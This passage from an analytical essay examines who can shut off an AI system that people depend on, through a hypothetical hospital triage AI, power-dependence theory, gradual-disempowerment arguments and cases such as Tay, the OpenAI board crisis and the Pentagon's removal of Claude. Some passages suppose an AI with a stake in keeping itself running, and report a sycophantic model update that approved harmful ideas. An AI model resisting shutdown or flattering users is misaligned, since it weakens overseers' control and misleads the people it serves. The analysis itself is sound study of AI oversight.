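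Even a system that passes this test may be pursuing someone else's goal. If the provider had tuned the ranking to favour patients who bring in more money, the system would act as if it wanted money, but the provider would be the one to welcome the result.

### The company behind the AI

A simpler reply is that the provider makes the demands and the AI is its tool. This assumes that the provider can change or withdraw the service, that it wants something from the people who rely on it, and that they have no better alternative. It doesn't require a theory of machine goals. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly this view. It proposes an index of the power held by groups that shape algorithms, such as technology companies, and deliberately leaves out the power of the algorithms themselves.

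The provider's position is easiest to see where people treat the AI as a friend. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, examines AI companions, which are programs designed for continuing personal conversation. Such a conversation appears to have two participants, but the provider is a third party that controls one of them. Lange gives three cases:

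- In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from its companion app, Replika. Users came back to companions they had known for months or years and found them "cold" and "distant".
- In 2023 and 2024 Character.AI gradually tightened its content filters. Characters became evasive or refused to discuss things they had discussed before.
- In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which became much more flattering and approved of harmful ideas. OpenAI called it "too sycophantic" and reversed the update within days.

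Lange says the provider has "constitutive control", meaning that it determines how the AI responds, can change those responses without the AI resisting, and can end the AI's existence as a conversation partner. No outsider has all three powers over a human friend. Parents who employ a nanny can set the hours and ask for stricter bedtimes, but if they dislike the nanny's temperament, they have to hire someone else. Luka could change its AI's temperament overnight while the conversation continued under the same name.

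A user can leave, and can often choose the companion's name and personality, but the provider sets the limits on these choices and can change them. The user can't refuse an update, keep the old companion or make the provider continue a service it wants to close. Complaining to the companion is useless because it didn't make the decision. Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane with words that Cyrano supplies. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, Christian couldn't answer for the words, and what she said to him wouldn't be addressed to Cyrano.

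Lange calls the provider's position "unilateral relationship revision power". Lange concludes that there is a weighty moral reason, though one that can be outweighed, against designing products that invite the trust of a personal relationship when the provider can change the AI at will. Terms of service don't remove the problem, just as a disclaimer wouldn't free a financial adviser of responsibility after months spent winning a client's confidence. Lange proposes that providers give notice of major changes, submit updates to independent review and help users move when a service closes, but admits that these measures would only partly make up for what is missing.

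That moral argument doesn't apply to the hospital, which has no friendship with its triage system to betray. But the people who run the system have the same kind of control. They could change the ranking overnight with an update, and pleading with the system would achieve nothing. The hospital is better protected than a Replika user, because it has lawyers and probably a contract that requires notice.

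Control over a product also differs from power over its users. A provider can impose the same updates on someone who would happily switch apps and someone who would grieve for months, but it can demand far more from the second person. Lange's analysis explains what the provider can do to users, and Emerson's explains how much users would accept to avoid it.

### One switch seen from both sides

Either the hospital or the provider can shut down the triage system at the hospital, and the hospital bears most of the loss in both cases.

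Suppose the provider raises its price by 20 a day. The hospital pays, because losing the service would cost it 60, and it would pay any increase below that. The provider's threat to shut off the service is fairly easy to believe, since doing so would cost the provider only 2. Shutdown is therefore a strong bargaining tool for the provider, while a hospital that shut off the service would mostly hurt itself.

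Competition would change this quickly. If a rival offered a system worth 95 a day to the hospital, compared with 100 for the present one, the hospital would lose only 5 a day by switching, apart from the trouble of changing over. The provider could then raise its price by no more than about 5 a day.

The provider and the hospital director can each shut the system down, but patients cannot. Either can do so without asking patients, who would bear much of the loss. When the director says that the hospital can always turn the system off, the director is describing control that patients do not have.

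Lange notes that a companion running on the user's own machine, with settings the user controls, is outside the provider's power because no outsider can revise it. A hospital could likewise run its own copy of the triage system. The provider could then no longer threaten to withdraw it, but stopping it would still cost the hospital 60 a day, and the clerks would still be gone. The hospital would be free of the provider's power but just as dependent on the system, as in the grid objection.

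### When nobody is in charge of the arrangement

Suppose the director tries to find out who made the hospital so dependent on the AI, and learns that nobody chose this outcome, though everyone involved had a reason for what they did. The finance committee let the clerks go because insurers would no longer pay for slow scheduling. The insurers set their rates by what other hospitals charge, and those hospitals had bought the same AI. The provider says it would gladly support a manual backup if any customer would pay for one.

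*Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2008) takes its title from a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is responsible for knocking down his house, but the tractor driver has orders from the bank, the bank has orders from the East, and the driver suggests that maybe there is nobody to shoot. Hayward and Lukes, both political theorists, disagree about whether to call this power.

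Steven Lukes says that power belongs to agents, whether individuals or groups, who could have acted otherwise. By this definition, officials who fail to fix a problem they could have fixed are powerful, even if they never noticed it. But people whose circumstances leave them no choice are powerless and only pass on the pressure they are under. Lukes wants to keep this distinction partly because powerful people like to blame the system.

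It is often hard to tell who could have acted otherwise. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, US defence officials said the constitution made state and local authorities responsible for responding first. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request and sent help. Lukes uses the episode to show that officials' power may be limited partly by what they believe its limits are. Similarly, a hospital director who says of an AI "we can't turn it off" may mean that turning it off is impossible, or that it would be expensive and nobody has tried. If a comparable hospital had managed on paper for a week, that would be strong evidence that it is possible.

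Clarissa Hayward thinks Lukes's definition leaves out too much. Her main example is American housing. From the 1930s to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on close to a third of new homes, and fewer than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. At that time, identifiable people could be blamed. But the policy also gave white homeowners an interest in property values and in who lived nearby, and that interest remained after the policy ended. Decades later, people looking after their own interests were still producing unequal housing with no official directing them. Hayward wants to call this power because people made the arrangement and could change it, and because it limits some much more than others.

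The hospital's dependence could develop in the same way. Someone decided to let the clerks go and could have kept them. Ten years later, the directors have inherited a hospital without clerks in a city where no one trains them, and every sensible decision they make adds to the dependence. Lukes would look for whoever could still change this, perhaps the health ministry. Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, instead judges an arrangement by how far it lets the people it affects help reshape it. Patients who can neither see nor challenge the ranking fare badly by that test, whoever is to blame.

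Dowding agrees with Lukes that structures don't have power, but thinks that people see power in too many places. He considers it a fallacy to infer from some people's powerlessness that others must be holding them back. He calls some groups "systematically lucky" because society's structure gives them what they want without their having to act. He told Zan Boag, in an interview for *New Philosopher* magazine, that he got the idea by wondering why British governments of both parties looked after farmers after the Second World War, when farmers were about 2 per cent of voters. One explanation was that the country needed food for strategic reasons, so the government already wanted what the farmers wanted.

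A provider whose customers renew every year because their clerks have retired is lucky in this sense. Lukes and Haglund reply that luck of this kind is suspiciously regular. They argue that lasting advantages usually rest on earlier political choices, which is why business has much less influence in Scandinavia than in some other capitalist countries, and that calling these advantages luck makes it look as if nobody caused them. Abizadeh partly agrees, because he thinks an agent can have power through its social position without acting, as long as it favours the result. A provider that likes automatic renewals has power by this test, but the grid still does not, because it doesn't favour any result.

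Dowding distinguishes power from luck by whether someone can respond when their interests are challenged. If the hospital demanded a lower price and the provider could only accept, the provider's past profits were luck. If the provider could threaten to withdraw the service, it already had power but hadn't needed to use it. With losses of 2 and 60, the provider has power.

How people describe the problem affects what they try to do about it. *Agency and structure* (2008), a later article by Dowding, argues that a description in terms of agents and one in terms of structures can both be true, and that the choice between them shows whom the speaker means to hold responsible. Dowding told Boag that stopping people from acting takes different measures from stopping something that happens without anyone knowing. A rule against sudden price rises would restrain a provider that exploits its customers,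 but it wouldn't help a city where nobody can schedule an operating theatre by hand. That city would need to pay for training.

### When states and firms no longer need workers

The largest version of the structural argument concerns whole societies. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. People influence these systems partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that need disappears, and the explicit controls weaken too.

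A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens well. AI may also give the state new ways to influence what citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. Their loss of influence in one area adds to their losses in others, because wealth buys political influence and shapes culture. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

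Emerson's equations describe the mechanism well. Suppose a government raises 80 units of revenue from taxes on work and 20 from taxes on AI profits. A strike by half the workforce costs it 40. If the figures later become 10 and 90, the same strike costs it 5. Citizens need the government's courts and pensions as much as ever, so the balance has moved against them although nobody set out to weaken them. (The figures are invented, and even at 80 units workers would have to strike together, which is the lesson of Mohseni's result about chokepoints.)

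This government would once have lost 20 by shutting down the AI and would now lose 90. Ministers therefore become less willing to shut it down during the same years that the public becomes less able to make them do so.

The economist Tyler Cowen challenges the argument of Kulveit and colleagues in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asking when humans were ever in control. He says an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies hardly ever unite against one person because there isn't enough collusion. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude either, and thinks cheap copies of leading models will keep ownership spread out. This is a good reply to the fear that AI systems will act together, but it is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't need collusion. A government that stops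 needing workers loses a reason to please them, even if it and other governments remain rivals.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote for representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax and redistribute AI wealth. People will probably keep these formal powers for a long time, but the dispute is over whether those powers will remain effective when a government that ignores an election has less to fear from strikes.

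I think the most damaging objection comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online. It accepts that most people may lose influence but questions how everyone could. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are human. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems are truthful and do what they want, these people will get plenty of warning that they are losing control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. The notes' guess is that a world where AI does what people intend but all humans lose power anyway is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

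The notes also describe how the less likely outcome might happen. About twenty leading AI companies compete to sell systems that flatter their users and play down the dangers. People who object use AI less and so lose influence to those who don't object. This is possible, but the objection seems right that owners and officials are more likely to gain the power the public loses. People who can't shut the AI down may not notice much difference between the two outcomes.

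Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without resisting. They include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that might stop the slide, such as protest and political organisation. Jedlička borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Expecting advanced AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives.

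People do resist, and a forecast should account for that, but what they achieve depends on what they can withhold. In the example, a strike is worth eight times as much before the change in revenue as after it, so if Jedlička is right to expect early conflict, that would be good for the public.

### Who has power over whom

More than one of these readings can be true of the same hospital. The provider may be pressing it to pay more, while nobody in particular is to blame for its lack of clerks.

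| Reading | Who has power over whom | What the off-switch gives |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is like the grid | Nobody gains power from the dependence, though an outage still hurts | A way out of results worse than the fallback |
| The AI acts as if it has goals | The AI over people who need it, and people over the AI if it has a stake in running | A threat against the AI, if people can bear the outage |
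| The provider uses the AI | The provider over hospitals and users, and the hospital over its patients | Strong leverage for the provider and a costly exit for the hospital |
| Nobody directs the arrangement | Only those who could still change it, or, if structures count, the arrangement over everyone in it | Little, because each switch-holder faces the same pressures |
| States and firms stop needing workers | Owners and officials over the public, or in the extreme case no human over anything important | Control for people who have ever more to lose by using it |

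## Cases in which a system was stopped, kept running or brought back

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about sixteen hours later. Tay learned partly from the people who wrote to it, and some of them quickly got it to post racist abuse. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised and said Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate such attacks. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It began repeating itself, and Microsoft took it down again.

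Tay was unusually easy to shut down. Microsoft ran the system, everyone could see the harm, and users had known Tay for less than a day, so almost any harm was reason enough to stop it. But even here, Microsoft wanted a chatbot that people could enjoy talking to, and shutting Tay down didn't provide one. Microsoft had to build another chatbot, Zo, which it released that December and which steered away from subjects such as politics.

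### When the switch-holder needs the people who object

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Although ChatGPT kept running throughout, the case is relevant to shutting down an AI because the board's formal power was unusually clear. The nonprofit board controlled the company, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on the board.

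Over the weekend Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. It then made clear that other staff could join them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to do so. Late on the following Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The board had the same legal powers on Tuesday as on Friday, but employees could now do much the same work, with the same chief executive, at Microsoft. The board could not replace 700 AI specialists if they left. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

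The employees' letter said the directors had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If so, at least some directors were willing to accept an enormous loss. That willingness would normally strengthen a threat to shut the company down, but here it didn't help the board much, because the staff would have moved the work to a company over which the board had no authority.

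Dependence may not be the whole explanation. The board gave almost no reasons in public, and a board with a detailed case might have kept more of its staff's support. The board also won concessions from Altman, who accepted an investigation and came back without a board seat. He regained the seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

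OpenAI's customers forced a smaller reversal in August 2025. On 7 August the company released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from the menu in ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they preferred GPT-4o's writing and some because they had become attached to the model. Altman promised the next day to restore it for paying subscribers, and the company did so within a week.

These users couldn't switch the model on or off and had no vote in the decision. They could only cancel their subscriptions and complain loudly. They had less power than the outcome may suggest, since keeping an old model available alongside a new one is a fairly small concession, and OpenAI didn't give up anything it cared about much.

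OpenAI tried again six months later. In January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the date. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that it had responded to the earlier complaints by making newer models warmer and adding more settings for tone. It had improved the fallback and waited for most people to move. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so those who remained could still have numbered several hundred thousand. They had as much reason to object as users did in August, but OpenAI risked losing far fewer people.

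### Six months to replace Claude

The dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the closest case so far to a large institution shutting off an AI system it relied on. At the start of 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software, which staff use in planning strikes.

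Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and said the uses that worried Anthropic were already forbidden. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying in February that ending the relationship was possible, but that there would "have to be an orderly replacement" first. Anthropic could tell from this remark that the Pentagon could not leave quickly.

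Anthropic did not concede, and the government carried out its threat. President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms, PBS reported. In early March the Pentagon formally named the company a supply-chain risk, which also restricted how military contractors could use its products. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would go to court, but also that the two sides had discussed a "smooth transition".

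A switch-holder might call a supplier a security risk and still rely on it for another six months because stopping at once can do more harm. If the hospital works on paper during a 30-day changeover, the outage does 60 units of harm a day, or 1,800 in total. Leaving the faulty system on for those 30 days does 25 units a day, or 750 in total. A phase-out does less harm than an immediate shutdown whenever the system's daily harm is below that of an outage, provided the replacement arrives on time. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic's restrictions would get in the way of some future operation, so it could tolerate a few more months of Claude.

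A phase-out also gives people time to resist. Air Force Times found military users who were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to be settled. One contractor complained that staff had only just got operators comfortable with using AI. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who have learned to rely on the old model takes far longer.

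People had reason to expect a reversal. In late August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two legal designations, which the court called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The judge also blocked the government-wide ban. The Pentagon kept replacing Claude anyway. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, slightly later than the six months allowed. He also said the Maven work had moved months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

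On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority saw a shutdown that the Pentagon did not control as a danger rather than a safeguard. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

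Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that by October the Pentagon had finished replacing Anthropic's AI and that the change had made no difference to operations. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the substitutes he named: models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines. Sankar also said that being able to switch between models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he had a reason to describe the switch as painless, as did Michael, who had helped to run it.

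There is little independent evidence of how much harm the change did. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in twenty minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But the official mostly blamed those systems, which did not allow staff to build AI agents, so better models alone would not have closed the gap. Military users might well have lost some speed or accuracy without anyone reporting an operational failure.

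The Pentagon first asked for Claude without the two restrictions. Anthropic did not give in to its threat to leave, so the Pentagon got models without those restrictions from other companies. It could do this because rivals offered comparable products and were willing to accept its terms. If every leading provider had insisted on the same restrictions, shutting off Claude would have brought the Pentagon no closer to its goal. Michael thought that relying on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute, since any provider might fall behind.

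Anthropic kept its restrictions, but it told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Judging by what each side stood to lose, Anthropic's position was strongest in February, when it was the only supplier, and weakened with each workload that moved to another supplier. An AI provider may be able to impose conditions on a powerful customer only until the customer installs a replacement.

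### A government order that took effect the same day

A far more abrupt shutdown came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US export-control directive suspending access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that the government believed it knew of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, but the directive gave no details.

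The order shows that officials sometimes have a quicker option than asking a court to have the power cut. It worked because the company obeyed. It was also imprecise, since an order about foreigners ended up shutting out Americans as well.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a program that screens requests for signs of misuse. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding.

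This stop lasted less than three weeks and ended with a changed system, which is much closer to steering than anything the hospital director could achieve. The officials who gave the order lost little from the outage, while Anthropic lost a good deal and had strong reasons to satisfy them quickly. Its customers could use its older models in the meantime, and Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days. Even so, a reviewer at ServeTheHome described a software project that stopped because the older models were much less accurate at it.

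A model that hospitals had built their work around for five years would have been much harder to suspend at 5:21 on a Friday. The officials could still have sent the same letter, but they would have had to expect calls from emergency departments across the country by that evening.

### Outages that nobody chose

Accidental outages show how stopping a system affects the people who depend on it. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud computing company, disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the AI search engine Perplexity. Some owners of internet-connected beds could not adjust them. Amazon attributed the fault to two automated processes that interfered with each other and left a database service in northern Virginia without a usable address.

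Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other Amazon services that depended on the database had built up backlogs and inconsistent records, so the whole system took about fifteen hours to return to normal. Estimates of an outage's harm should therefore include the time until normal service resumes, which can be much longer than the time the switch is off. At the hospital's rate of 60 units a day, three hours come to 7.5 units and fifteen hours to 37.5.

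The outage also showed that some fallbacks were not independent. A company with two suppliers might have found that both rented computers in the same Amazon region. A hospital makes the same mistake if it plans to send its patients to a neighbour that uses the same AI provider.

An earlier failure shows that the harm from the same stop can depend heavily on how good the fallback is. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It hit several large US airlines that morning, and most recovered within a couple of days. Delta's crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the disruption, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million.

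Both failures suggest that claims of total dependence need checking, since airlines and banks resumed business after a day or week of severe disruption. But they don't show whether anyone would have chosen to stop these systems. In both cases, everyone knew that engineers were trying to restore the service as fast as they could. People may be much less patient with an outage when they know that somebody could end it by pressing a button.

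### Costly stops that went ahead

Aviation provides the best evidence that people will sometimes stop a system they rely on heavily. At about 9:45 a.m. on 11 September 2001, after hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, Ben Sliney of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered every civil aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. It was his first day as the agency's national operations manager. The official commission on the attacks called the order "unprecedented". About 4,500 aircraft landed safely, and soon after noon there were no civil flights left in the air over the country.

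Several things made this possible. Everyone with a television could see the danger, and nobody knew how many more aircraft the hijackers held. One agency had authority over the whole airspace and was in radio contact with the pilots, who knew how to carry out the order. It was what Yampolskiy calls implicit control, meaning a stop at the first safe place, because an aircraft that stops in mid-air falls. Canada took more than 200 diverted flights, so the fallback depended partly on another country.

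People also had reason to think the stop would be short. Commercial flights began again two days later, as airports met new security rules. The FAA did not have to pay for the outage. Airlines lost heavily, and within two weeks Congress voted them $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. An airline executive deciding alone, with the company's money at risk, would have found it much harder to give Sliney's order.

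The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted much longer and began much less decisively. A MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December an FAA analysis estimated that, if nothing changed, the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. On 10 March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA was still saying it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the MAX only on 13 March, citing new evidence that the two crashes were similar.

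The FAA had the formal power to ground the MAX throughout. It had an estimate of the harm for three months but did not act on it until a second crash made the danger plain. By the time it grounded the aircraft, most other countries had already banned it from their airspace, so the agency would have had to defend being nearly alone in letting it fly. This is a discouraging precedent for AI systems that do harm gradually, because a badly ranked triage list will never cause a single, visible disaster like a plane crash.

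Once it began, though, the grounding lasted 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing expected it to cost more than $18 billion. Airlines managed because they had other aircraft. Southwest, the largest American operator of the MAX, had 34 MAXs in a fleet of about 750. The FAA could also specify the software changes and pilot training needed to return the MAX to service, then inspect each aircraft before it flew. It would be harder to write such requirements for an AI model whose makers can't say exactly why it ranks one patient above another.

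In 2001 the FAA grounded nearly all flights for two days, and in 2019 it grounded one aircraft model for 20 months. It has never had to ground all flights for 20 months. A shutdown of an AI system that served every hospital, with no older model to fall back on, would be as broad as the 2001 grounding and perhaps as long as the 2019 one. Most passengers can also postpone a journey, but a patient with a ruptured appendix cannot postpone treatment.

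### The cases side by side

| Case | Who stopped it | Who relied on it | Main loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft | Hardly anyone | Embarrassment | Withdrawn after 16 hours; a brief accidental return |
| OpenAI's chief executive, 2023 | The board | Staff and investors | Nearly all the staff | Reinstated within five days |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI | Users who preferred it | Subscribers' goodwill | Back within a week for paying users |
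| GPT-4o, 2026 | OpenAI | A small remainder of users | Little to OpenAI | Retired from ChatGPT |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The US government | Military staff and contractors | Retraining; billions to Anthropic, by its account | Replaced over about seven months |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The US government, through Anthropic | Early customers | Interrupted work | Restored in under three weeks; Fable 5 had a new filter |
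| Amazon outage, 2025 | Nobody | Banks, apps and their users | Lost business | Normal service after about 15 hours |
| US civil flights, 2001 | FAA | Airlines and travellers | Billions to airlines | Resumed after two days |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | FAA and other regulators | Boeing and airlines | More than $18 billion to Boeing | Cleared to fly in the US after 20 months |

The 2001 flight grounding shows that a system can be stopped even when people rely on it heavily. The OpenAI board case shows that a clear legal right to stop something does not guarantee that it will stop. The table also fits the idea that the loss from a shutdown matters less when it falls on people other than those who can order it, and when the people who rely on the system have alternatives.

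We can't tell from these cases how strong these effects are, because several things changed together in most of them. The Pentagon, for example, had months of notice, several rival suppliers and a great deal of money, and nobody can rerun the dispute with only one of those advantages. As far as anyone knows, none of the systems had a stake in the outcome. The resistance came from employees, customers, soldiers and shareholders, so these cases are a better guide to companies and agencies that use AI than to an AI that wanted to keep running.

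The table also doesn't show how often stops succeed. These cases are famous because somebody used the power to stop a system or visibly lost it. Newspapers are unlikely to report that a hospital director considered the consequences of an outage and accepted a bad ranking. They are even less likely to report a case in which nobody at the hospital suggested turning the system off.

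## Four ways to rebalance a dependent relationship, and where each fails

A medical director who relies too heavily on the triage system to stop it may still be able to change that relationship. Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable because a party with an advantage tends to use it, which gives the other party a reason to change the relationship. His equations allow exactly four such changes, which he called balancing operations.

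Let A be the provider and B the hospital. The provider's advantage is the hospital's dependence minus the provider's, Dba − Dab, which was 60 − 2 = 58 a day. Each party's dependence rises the more it wants what the other supplies, and falls if it can get the same thing elsewhere.

| Balancing operation | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The hospital wants less of what the provider supplies | Dba falls |
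| Alternatives | The hospital finds other ways to get it | Dba falls |
| Giving status | The provider wants more of what the hospital supplies | Dab rises |
| Coalition | The provider can no longer get that elsewhere | Dab rises |

Dba also measures what the hospital loses in an outage, so withdrawal and alternatives, which reduce Dba, make a shutdown easier to bear. Giving status and forming a coalition improve the hospital's bargaining position, but it still loses 60 a day while the system is down.

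### Using the system for less

Emerson illustrated the operations with the two playmates, one of whom has found another friend and begun to dominate. The other may tire of playing on those terms and lose interest in playing together. Emerson expected this withdrawal mainly when circumstances blocked the other three operations.

A hospital can withdraw by using AI for fewer patients. Suppose it sorts half of them by hand. It then gets 50 a day from the patients the AI sorts and 20 from the rest, or 70 in all. If the AI stops, the hospital gets 40, so an outage loses it 30 a day instead of 60. But it also gives up 30 a day while the AI is working. In this simple model, the reduction in outage losses always equals the amount given up each day, because both equal the AI's lead over the fallback on the work moved to paper. Emerson's child avoids this tradeoff by no longer wanting to play, but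 patients will still want treatment.

Giving up AI to reduce dependence could harm patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. At those rates, a clinic that gave up AI might find 14 fewer cancers in every 10,000 women. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, by contrast, access to GPT-4, now a very old model, made no significant difference to doctors' scores. Those doctors would have lost little by giving it up, but doing so would hardly have reduced their dependence either.

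Withdrawal is more worthwhile if it keeps people in practice. Suppose the value of the paper fallback would otherwise fall from 40 to 10, but sorting a tenth of patients by hand keeps it at 40. The hospital then gives up 6 a day, but loses 54 instead of 90 in an outage.

Even 6 a day may be too much if other hospitals don't make the same sacrifice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that people who refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind competitors who do, and that the resulting dependence reinforces itself. AI systems begin by writing emails and doing paperwork, and later run departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace, everyone else needs more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take over again, and shutting the systems off does more and more harm. Armies are under even more pressure, since a force that gave up AI could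 lose a war.

Countries can have the same worry about acting alone. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The superintelligences in the headline are in the United States.

Hendrycks and colleagues are making a forecast and don't measure the strength of the pressure, which surely varies. The only emergency department within fifty miles can survive being a little slow, while a trading firm probably can't. Rules can also reduce the penalty for being slow. If a health ministry required every hospital to sort a tenth of its patients by hand, no hospital would fall behind the others by doing so.

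### Keeping another way to do the work

Emerson's example of cultivating alternatives was that builders who can borrow from only one lender will welcome a second. He found a similar pattern among the Hopi, a Native American people whose children depended on many "mothers" in an extended family, so no single relationship carried all the strain.

If the hospital hires and trains enough staff to get 85 a day without the AI, it loses 100 − 85 = 15 a day during an outage, and the provider's advantage falls from 58 to 13.

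This could be enough to make the provider correct the ranking of elderly patients. The director tolerates the ranking's 25 units of harm a day when an outage causes 60. When an outage causes only 15, the hospital would be better off without the system, so the director can credibly threaten to stop using it. The provider should then correct the ranking, because that hurts it less than losing the hospital, and the hospital would not need to use the off-switch.

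A smaller improvement might not have this effect. An outage has to cost less than 25, so the fallback has to be worth more than 75. Raising it from 40 to 70 would make an outage much less harmful, but the director's threat would still be empty. If the hospital reaches 85, the corrected ranking alone would justify spending up to 25 a day on the extra staff, even if the AI never stopped.

### How quickly skills fade

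A fallback of 85 keeps that value only while the staff can still do the work. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some afterwards. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The medical news site HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true drop may have been slight or very large.

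This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the main objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also did not fall significantly, though a loss of skill would be expected to lower it.

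A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
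|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods. But some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last period, one of them only 14, so the study could have missed a modest decline. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may never have come to rely on it.

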